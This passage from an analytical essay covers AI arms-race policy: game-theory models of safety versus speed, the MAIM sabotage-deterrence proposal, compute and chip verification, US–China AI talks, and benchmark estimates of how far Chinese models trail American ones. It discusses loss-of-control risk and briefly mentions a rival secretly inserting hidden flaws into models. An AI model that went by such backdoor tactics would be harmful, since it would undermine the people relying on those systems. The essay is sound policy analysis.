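With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.25 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. At that level, the follower would get 0.05 whether it overtook (0.25 − 0.2) or stayed behind (0.2 × 0.25). If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the follower would get almost 0.3 by overtaking and only 0.1 by staying behind. With a lead of 0.4, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.5 without giving the follower a reason to overtake.

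| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 0% |

Both camps can use this result. Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a larger lead, and in the model doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety. Even the follower benefits, since its expected payoff rises from 0.05 to 0.1. But halving the enmity increases safety just as much. If a policy doubles both the lead and the enmity, moving from the third row of the table to the second, the chance of disaster stays at 50 per cent. In the model, a measure such as chip controls therefore reduces the risk only if it increases the lead proportionally more than the enmity.

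In most versions of the model, extra teams also increase the danger, because each has to cut more corners to have a chance of winning. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Weak teams then take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, though only a few could plausibly compete at the frontier.

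More surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If e and μ are both 1, the formulas give two teams a 50 per cent chance of disaster when they know neither team's capability, and about 67 per cent when they know both. With five teams, the figures are 80 and 83 per cent. The risk rises because a leader has more reason to cut its precautions when it can see a rival close behind. The result is awkward for governments, which want good intelligence about each other and might need it to verify an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

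The model does not allow teams to steal from each other, attack each other, agree to stop or invest in becoming more capable. Teams also make a single choice, whereas real competitors react to each other for years. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant suggested adding a government regulator to the model and pointed out that some safety work also makes AI more useful. If so, precautions slow teams down less than the model assumes.

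The model also assumes that the leader always spends its whole lead on safety, because winning by a wider margin is worth nothing to it. A real company or government might prefer to extend its lead, so advocates of a large lead need to show that the leader would spend it on safety, which the model takes for granted. The model also assumes that a disaster is worse than a rival's victory by at most 1, the value of one's own success. That limit is far too low for anyone who thinks AI could cause human extinction.

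### When disaster is worse than defeat

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) remove that limit in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, while pausing carries no such risk. The harm from a catastrophe, C, can be any size, and a value of 1 means the catastrophe is as bad as a safe victory is good.

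Their formulas give specific thresholds. Suppose that the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and there is fairly little uncertainty about the technology (their σ is 0.1). Then there are three possibilities:

- If C is below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each state pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races if it expects the other to race.
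- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

A fourth outcome is possible when one state is ahead. With a lead of 0.2 and a C of 2, the leader pauses whatever the follower does, but the follower always races. The leader's chance of winning falls from 88 to 62 per cent, which it accepts because it fears a catastrophe more. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of a lead, since the leader's caution gives the follower an opportunity to sprint.

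Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in each state's own interest. But in their model a state that pauses can still win, so their "pause" resembles very careful development more than a real halt, in which both sides would give up the chance to win. They also argue that governments increasingly recognise the danger, though much of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, including a Biden executive order that Trump later revoked.

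### Whether restraint is the better choice

Advocates often describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that description and revise the payoffs in three steps:

| Outcome for one country | Advocates' view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding cooperation |
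|---|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the final column, the situation has become a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each country prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. Mutual restraint can last if each side trusts the other enough.

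Restraint becomes attractive only in the last step, which adds the value of cooperation. In the second column of numbers, the situation is still a prisoner's dilemma. In the third, racing never does worse than holding back and does better if the rival races, so a country with any doubt about its rival would race. The arguments about risk therefore need a workable agreement, or perhaps a form of deterrence, to support the case against racing.

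Katzke and Futerman also describe a trust dilemma, with a larger reward for restraint. Each side gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for restraint and 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p for racing. Restraint is therefore better when p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With the final payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, p must be above a third for restraint to be better.

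These thresholds are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order. But they do support the view that a government does not need to be certain its rival is complying if mutual restraint is far better than a race. If restraint is only slightly better, even good monitoring might not give enough confidence.

### What the advocates reply

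Advocates of racing can reply that an American pause would not stop China. If China races anyway, most of the danger remains, and the United States has given up its chance to win. Katzke and Futerman concede that this reasoning can be sound. In one of their examples, the United States believes that it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. A government that cared only about national survival would build superintelligence, since that is the smaller risk.

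The government in this example would hold back if an agreement brought the Chinese risk below 10 per cent, or if it came to believe its own risk was above 20 per cent. Critics therefore have to show either that American restraint would make China less likely to race or that control is much harder than the government thinks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly argue that American restraint would influence China. They take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race anyway, because they think such certainty is unrealistic. They argue that if the United States raced, China would conclude that it had to race too, while restraint would leave room for deterrence and negotiation. Rendall and colleagues likewise warn that the United States could provoke a contest and then lose it. This argument is plausible if China has not yet committed itself to a race, but much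 weaker if it has. Tegmark's claim that an American race "virtually guarantees" a Chinese one is stronger than his argument supports, since a country may lack the chips to follow or choose other priorities.

A commenter on Tegmark's essay raised the hardest case, in which China refuses to cooperate and pursues AGI with worse safety plans than America's. The commenter thought the United States would then have to race or hope that China changed course, but saw too little evidence that this was happening. Tegmark's position does not depend on Chinese cooperation in the same way, because if AGI would almost certainly escape control, building it first would bring the disaster sooner, even if China was determined to build it later.

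Other advocates reply that alignment may be solvable. Another commenter on the essay proposed training models on large collections of examples of human values before they become capable enough to manipulate their trainers, and argued that only one of many approaches needed to succeed. Tegmark answered that this plan lacked the numerical limit on risk that regulators require for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The commenter thought several imperfect safeguards together might justify confidence without a formal proof.

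Neither side can yet settle how hard alignment will be. One good method might be enough, but developers would have to identify it before relying on it, and a race gives them less time to do so. If alignment turned out to be easy, the loss-of-control objection would be much weaker, but the dangers of war and misuse would remain.

The same exchange helped to clarify the comparison with permanent dictatorship. The first step towards such a dictatorship is that people keep control of AI, so its probability can be written as:

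P(permanent dictatorship) = P(people keep control) × P(permanent dictatorship if people keep control)

Two people can agree on how likely controlled AI is to lead to dictatorship and still disagree about whether dictatorship or loss of control is the greater danger. If both put that likelihood at 50 per cent, the one who sees a 90 per cent chance that people keep control will put the overall risk of dictatorship at 45 per cent and the risk of losing control at 10 per cent. The one who sees only a 20 per cent chance of keeping control will put those risks at 10 per cent and 80 per cent. This explains why Amodei and Tegmark can both take AI seriously and recommend nearly opposite strategies.

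Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people achieve specific goals. Countries would adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as they do for medicines, and AGI would stay off the market until its developers could show that they could control it. He would apply standards to the development of AGI as well as its sale, because very dangerous research also needs limits. He thinks tool AI could provide most of the benefits, and that AGI would be worth waiting a couple of decades for.

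Critics noted that this proposal defines tool AI as safe and leaves regulators the hard task of deciding which systems qualify. A controllable assistant might also help someone build an uncontrollable system. The distinction between tool AI and other systems has become more important as companies use AI agents to develop AI, a practice that Rendall and colleagues describe as possibly an early stage of an intelligence explosion. A country that banned such agents would give up a large advantage, so Tegmark's claim that each country would adopt strict standards out of self-interest holds only if governments already share much of his view of the risk.

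Rendall and colleagues suggest a more modest step that does not require a pause or a treaty. A country could share its methods for keeping AI under control, even with its rivals, because it gains nothing if they lose control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In the Armstrong model, better safety methods would let a team take more precautions for the same loss of speed. Sharing could therefore appeal to people who want to win the race as well as people who want to end it, although a method that also made AI more capable would be harder to share.

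## Deterrence and agreements as alternatives to racing

A government will hold back from a race only if it has reason to think its rival will too. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that the threat of sabotage could provide that reason. They expect countries to sabotage any AI project that seems about to give a rival power over everyone else, and they want governments to turn this expectation into a stable form of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief executive who led the 2021 commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

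They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) of the Cold War. A country might attack because it feared a rival's dominance, as Katzke and Futerman argued, or because it feared the rival might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either fear could be reason enough, so the country would not have to know how hard superintelligence is to control before acting. It could begin by covertly interfering with training runs, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres and finally wider hostilities.

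Under the strategy, governments would also keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and invest in their own AI industries so that they did not fall behind. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests treating the chips more like uranium. These parts are less controversial than the threat of sabotage. For that threat to work, a country has to see what its rival is doing, recognise when the rival has gone too far and be able to disrupt the rival's work, all without starting a war.

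### Seeing the rival's project

Frontier AI is hard to hide at present. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that it requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They add that security at most laboratories is so lax that a well-resourced state can access their information.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that this will last. Developers might spread training across many sites or conceal their data centres, and a rival that can see a data centre may still not know how dangerous the system inside is. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis points out that even developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities. He adds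 that a model can improve considerably after its initial training, so a spy's report could soon be out of date.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give countries the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because a country needs inspections to know whether its rival has crossed the line, but is supposed to obtain them by threatening to act when the rival crosses it. The argument may be less circular than he suggests, since satellite images of a huge new data centre could justify a demand for inspection without proving anything about the models inside.

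Deterring states is also in some tension with keeping models from terrorists. Delaney observes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who favours MAIM might not want laboratories to adopt the highest level of cybersecurity, because rivals need to see what the laboratories are doing. A laboratory could perhaps keep out criminals while remaining open to the best foreign spies, but those spies might also copy the model and then guard their copy badly.

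### Recognising the threshold

The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from current research, where AI assists people. They agree with their critics that "AGI" is too vague to be a useful red line.

Assisted research can gradually turn into automated research. A company might let AI write its code, then design its experiments, then decide which experiments to run, with people checking less each month. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, since no single step seems worth a war. Abecassis also thinks the line comes too late, because if a recursion took only days or weeks, a rival would have almost no time to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at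 months to years.

They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a very destructive cyberattack. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives a similar example, that NATO countries might shoot down Russian aircraft under conditions nobody has spelled out.

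These examples support the view that a vague threat can deter, but they involve events that both governments can observe, such as a blackout or an aircraft crossing a border. A gradual change in who runs the experiments inside a company is much harder to observe, so the two sides could disagree about whether it had happened.

Abecassis would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, because both are easier to monitor. But this would use deterrence to prevent advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues want development to continue with less danger of anyone dominating.

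### Disrupting the project

Sabotage may only delay a project. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and return to an earlier saved version. According to MIRI's essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have affected. In several tabletop exercises, where people act out a crisis, Abecassis has also seen the United States and China covertly sabotage each other, and both countries' projects slowed down but neither stopped. He acknowledges that this is a small sample.

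Physical attacks could do more damage, but RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubt that either country could carry out enough of them. They argue that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr repeats this argument in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the supply chain is a weaker point, because powerful states could block the best AI hardware for months or years. In a subtler method that Delaney mentions, China could insert hidden flaws into American models, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the US armed forces afraid to rely on those models.

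Rehman and his colleagues raise a more basic problem. A country that gives up its project loses it, and a country that continues and suffers sabotage also loses it, so it might as well continue. A simple calculation shows when this reasoning holds. Let V be the value a government places on completing its project, q the chance that sabotage stops it, and k the additional cost of being attacked, including wasted investment and the risk of war. If stopping is worth 0, continuing is worth:

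(1 − q) × V − q × k

The threat works only if this is negative, so k, the additional loss, must be greater than V × (1 − q)/q. If sabotage has a 90 per cent chance of success, k has to exceed about 11 per cent of V. If the chance is 50 per cent, k has to exceed V. A government that expects superintelligence to make it secure for ever will set V very high.

Abecassis reaches much the same conclusion using two terms from deterrence theory. Deterrence by denial persuades a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens to make it suffer even if the project succeeds. He thinks MAIM is too weak to work by denial and would have to rely on punishment, which carries a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation. Even the threat of nuclear war might not be enough. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that nuclear deterrence fails if a state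 considers the loss of its sovereignty worse than war.

V would be much lower if stopping meant that the rival stopped too, because the government would be giving up a possible advantage without accepting defeat. Threats are therefore likely to work better alongside an offer of mutual restraint, and MAIM's supporters want both. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the threat can be useful even against a determined rival, because it forces the rival to spend money on protecting its data centres and may steer it towards less alarming methods. If the rival refuses every request for talks, others also learn something about its intentions.

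### Keeping escalation under control

Hendrycks and colleagues want countries to agree on a ladder of responses, so that small acts of sabotage serve as warnings and leave time for talks. They also suggest building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. But a country might not know how far a conflict had escalated. In 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If China attacked a training run as a warning, the United States could regard it as the start of a war.

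Rehman and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other for signs of a breakthrough and is ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War nuclear deterrence, which worked because each superpower could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. Under MAIM, a state would aim to strike before its rival finishes developing its AI.

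Hendrycks and Khoja accept the difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme. But they say their critics really object to a race to superintelligence. They argue that governments would spy on each other's projects and prepare to disrupt them even without MAIM, and that talks about red lines would make misjudgement less likely. This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that a race would otherwise be peaceful. It is a weaker argument for adopting sabotage as a doctrine, since governments could hold the same talks while promising not to attack.

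They also argue that a country can fear sabotage of its project without knowing who might carry it out. That is true, but a country that has been attacked has to decide whom to blame. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because it cannot otherwise compete. If the United States blamed China for a Russian attack, the ladder would offer little protection.

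Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but an attack on the territory of a nuclear power would be far more dangerous. In their working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in which a state might attack to secure AGI's advantages or to deny them to a rival. They conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

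This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on the lagging country being willing to attack. The greater danger might come from a country that had just reached AGI and wanted to stop everyone else from doing so. American strategists are also considering what to do if the United States is behind. In CNAS's August 2026 report, Jacob Stokes urged the US government to study the feasibility of strikes on Chinese data centres, including strikes before China reached AGI. William Hartung, an arms analyst, called it "the height of recklessness" to strike them over what they might do in future.

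Deterrence also requires leaders to take AI seriously, but those who do may be more tempted to attack. The newsletter Import AI describes this as a trap for AI policy experts, who normally assume that it is better to keep governments informed.

Delaney has tried to estimate how likely MAIM is to slow AI development, using three probabilities:

- There is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
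- If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out enough sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months.
- If it does, there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The same figures give a 17 per cent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States refuses to back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). The inputs are one analyst's judgements, but they suggest that relying on MAIM to slow AI also carries a substantial risk of a dangerous confrontation.

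### Resilience instead of sabotage

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite policy. The United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while watching them closely and investing enough to avoid falling far behind. The United States would also disperse and protect its data centres, and prepare the rest of society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

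Hendrycks and Khoja think hidden and heavily protected projects would cause panic. Mazarr, by contrast, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no country is suddenly at another's mercy. If he is right, protecting data centres mainly removes the temptation to attack them. But if an intelligence explosion is possible, the same measures could hide one until it was too late to respond.

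As with Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, a country that gained overwhelming power could break its promise. Delaney suggests that the United States could write the promise into its AI systems, which would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without that rule. China would need a way to check that the rule existed and worked. The United States might also be reluctant to give a machine a veto over its foreign policy.

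### What an agreement could limit

An agreement could restrict automated AI research, the size of training runs, the number of chips a country holds, or chip production. Automated research is closest to the danger but the hardest to observe. Chip factories are easy to observe, but limiting their output would also hold back a great deal of harmless AI.

Training runs fall somewhere in between. California's law uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and might manage 40 per cent of that in practice. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 2.9 million chip-days, or 32,000 chips working for 90 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips might use around 45 megawatts, enough for tens of thousands of homes. A site that size would be hard to hide from a determined intelligence agency, though the agency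 would have more difficulty telling it apart from an ordinary data centre.

Inspectors would have to count chips quite accurately. If a country had a million chips and inspectors could account for 95 per cent of them, the missing 50,000 could complete the same run in about 58 days. If they could account for 99 per cent, the remaining 10,000 would need more than nine months, which would give other countries more time to discover them. A country could also build up a secret stock before the agreement came into force.

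Hendrycks and Khoja mention that countries could check compliance by verifying where chips are and by using AI to help inspect data centres. For example, a chip could show that it was near a known server by answering the server's signals quickly enough. An AI inspector could examine a developer's code and report to the other country only whether the code followed the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets, but both countries would have to trust the inspector. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI itself might help monitor arms control agreements and enable countries to make binding commitments, though it could not help verify a ban on building AGI, because it would have to be built first.

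Better software would gradually undermine any fixed limit. If new methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a system that takes 32,000 chips today would need about 3,600 in two years and 400 in four. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit, which would subject more and more ordinary users to regulation. Developers could also improve an existing model without another large training run, or divide the work among smaller sites.

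Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear arms control looks straightforward compared with these problems. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, also discusses the limits of traditional arms control. Still, an agreement only has to make cheating slow or visible enough for the other side to respond before losing too much. Agreements and deterrence support each other here, because inspections can reveal a violation and the threat of sabotage gives a country some means of responding.

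Hendrycks and colleagues think a moratorium would be ineffective without verification. Delaney thinks research on verification is worthwhile for both supporters and critics of MAIM, because it would give governments the option of an agreement later. A strict agreement would have serious drawbacks. Everyone would give up useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspectors might learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

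The United States and China could start with a narrower aim, such as preventing terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. Neither would have to give up an advantage over the other. Mazarr includes this kind of coordination in his plan. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study when shared risks might lead the two countries to cooperate on nonproliferation.

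### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Stokes had said beforehand that the best result would be for both sides to find the talks "constructive", so these modest steps went slightly further than he expected.

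An incident channel could help prevent escalation. If a data centre failed or an AI system attacked foreign computers, the two governments could ask each other what had happened before deciding how to respond. The channel would be much less useful for detecting a secret project, because a government hiding one would have no reason to report it.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The statements are compatible but describe different commitments. A guardrail could be almost any safety measure, and each government could claim that it already keeps AI under human control.

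Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and Chinese leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, November 2026). No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, so it is unclear what counts as a military decision, or whether a person who approves hundreds of AI recommendations an hour would count as involved.

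None of these commitments limits training runs, chips or automated AI research. Even the military commitment would be hard to verify, because a weapon that waits for human approval can look exactly like one that does not, and a software update may be enough to turn one into the other.

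## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

The best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones for most of 2026. Published estimates range more widely, from a few weeks to nine months, largely because people measure different things. All these estimates are far below the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wants, and below the 12-to-24-month lead in the more hopeful of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028.

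Every model that has topped the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 is American. The index, one of the broadest public measures of AI capability, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes it. Up to December 2025, the best Chinese model was on average 7 months behind, and the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

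### Counting a lag in months

A backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first had the ability that the follower has now. A forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that people usually mean the backward-looking lag, which relies on known dates. A government that wants to know how long its advantage will last needs the forward-looking lag, which is a forecast and can be much longer. In July 2026, scaling01 put the backward-looking lag at about five months, but past trends suggested that Chinese companies would not match Claude Mythos Preview until 11 months after its launch that April.

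Measuring even a backward-looking lag requires some judgement, because companies release models weeks or months apart and two models rarely get the same score. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. On Epoch's index it scored between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.3 Codex from 5 February and GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March. Its lag is 5.3 months if measured from GPT-5.3 Codex, which scored slightly lower, and 4.4 months if measured from GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored slightly higher.

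Another approach is to draw a trend line through each country's leading models and measure the time between the lines. Using this method, scaling01 found that Chinese models lagged by 6.1 months. Trend lines depend less on who released a model last, but they are slow to reflect a breakthrough, and Kimi K3 might have been one.

Epoch calculates the lag for each day as the time since the leading American model was last no better than the best Chinese model available that day, treating models within one point of each other as equal. The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, then drops. With Epoch's more recent scores, the lag was 7.1 months on the day before Moonshot released Kimi K3 and 4.4 months on the day of the release, so someone could quote either number in good faith.

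Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The pace for models without this training is 6 points a year. At the faster pace, a one-point gap equals about 26 days of progress. The table applies Epoch's rule to three Chinese models, each on its release date, ignoring all other Chinese models. It also gives the time since the American trend line passed the same score.

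| Model | Released in 2026 | Epoch score | Lag by Epoch's rule | Lag by American trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April | 149.2 | 6.5 months | 9.2 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.0 | 6.9 months | 8.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July | 157.3 | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |

The two methods' estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag differ by almost three months, although they use the same scores. Epoch's rule is also sensitive to tiny differences in score. GPT-5 Pro counts as better than DeepSeek V4 Pro because it scored 1.05 points higher. If the difference had been 0.99, the lag would have been 5.2 months instead of 6.5.

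The scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months on the trend line. A reported change of one month in China's lag behind the United States is therefore well within the measurement error.

Chinese models could stay the same number of months behind American ones and still fall further behind in ability, because progress has sped up. A seven-month lag equalled about 3.5 points at the old pace of 6 points a year, and equals about 8 points at the new pace.

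### Models that companies have not released

All these calculations use release dates, but a company may have a model for months before the public does. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it and 15 weeks before it released Claude Fable 5, a model of similar ability, to the public. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that US officials also delayed the release of the latest American models by several weeks because they feared that hackers would use them.

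If Chinese companies release their models sooner after finishing them, the real lag is longer than the lag between public releases. scaling01 suggests that the more thorough safety testing at American companies might add a month to the lag. But Chinese companies may also have better models than they have released, and outsiders have even less information about those. Internal models matter most in the race to AGI because a company could use them to speed up its own research before anyone else had seen them.

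### The US government's measurements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a method that psychologists developed for exams, called item response theory. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. A model has an ability θ, a task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is:

P = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. The chance approaches 100 per cent for much easier tasks and 0 for much harder ones. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the models' results on all the tasks, giving equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. This produces one number for each model, which is convenient but hides large differences between fields.

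CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. (The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.) In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, CAISI (2026) gave the Chinese model 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260 points. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of:

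10^(460/400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

How much the gap matters depends on how hard the task is. If GPT-5.5 has a 99 per cent chance of solving a task, the formula gives DeepSeek V4 Pro about 88 per cent. If GPT-5.5 has a 90 per cent chance, DeepSeek's falls to 39 per cent, and if GPT-5.5 has a 50 per cent chance, DeepSeek's is 7 per cent. The two models would therefore seem nearly equal on easy work but very unequal on work at the limit of GPT-5.5's ability.

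CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, with abilities similar to those of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. The results varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
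| Fixing faults in real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 74% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Mathematics competition (SMT 2025) | 96% | 99% |

The near-parity in mathematics is weak evidence of parity in research. The tests use problems for strong school students, and both models solve almost all of them, so the scores can no longer show much difference between the two. scaling01 noted that on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems, even Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

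### Public and unpublished tests

V4 Pro did better in DeepSeek's own technical report. On the tests the company chose, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The estimated lag was therefore two months or eight, depending on the tests used.

One possible reason is that questions from public tests end up in the training data, by accident or on purpose, so a model can do well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on PortBench, which CAISI keeps unpublished to prevent this, and on the ARC-AGI-2 questions CAISI used, which only a few outside parties may have seen.

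Leaked questions cannot explain everything, because the hacking challenges are public and the gap there was even wider. A more important reason may be that PortBench and the hacking challenges require a model to work for a long time with software tools, where one early mistake can spoil the rest. CAISI had found a similar pattern in November 2025, when it tested Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking. The model scored 93 per cent on one mathematics competition, against 92 per cent for GPT-5, but solved only 40 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test, against 74 per cent for GPT-5.

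Moonshot's results for Kimi K3 show how much the choice of tests can matter even if every score is correct. The company published results from 35 tests, and Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent, and scaling01 found none on cybersecurity or serious mathematics. The results are good evidence that Kimi K3 could write code about as well as current American models, but poor evidence about its general ability.

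### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

The next two Chinese models CAISI tested were fewer months behind the frontier. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in cybersecurity.

The Chinese model's four-month lag in cybersecurity left it well behind, because American models had improved quickly during those months. CAISI used ExploitBench, a test in which a model receives a known flaw in the software behind the Chrome browser and tries to build an attack from it. GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent, while GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent and Mythos Preview 57 per cent. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro and about half of Mythos Preview's 80 per cent. Z.ai had placed its model between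 Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly worse on PortBench than the older Opus 4.6.

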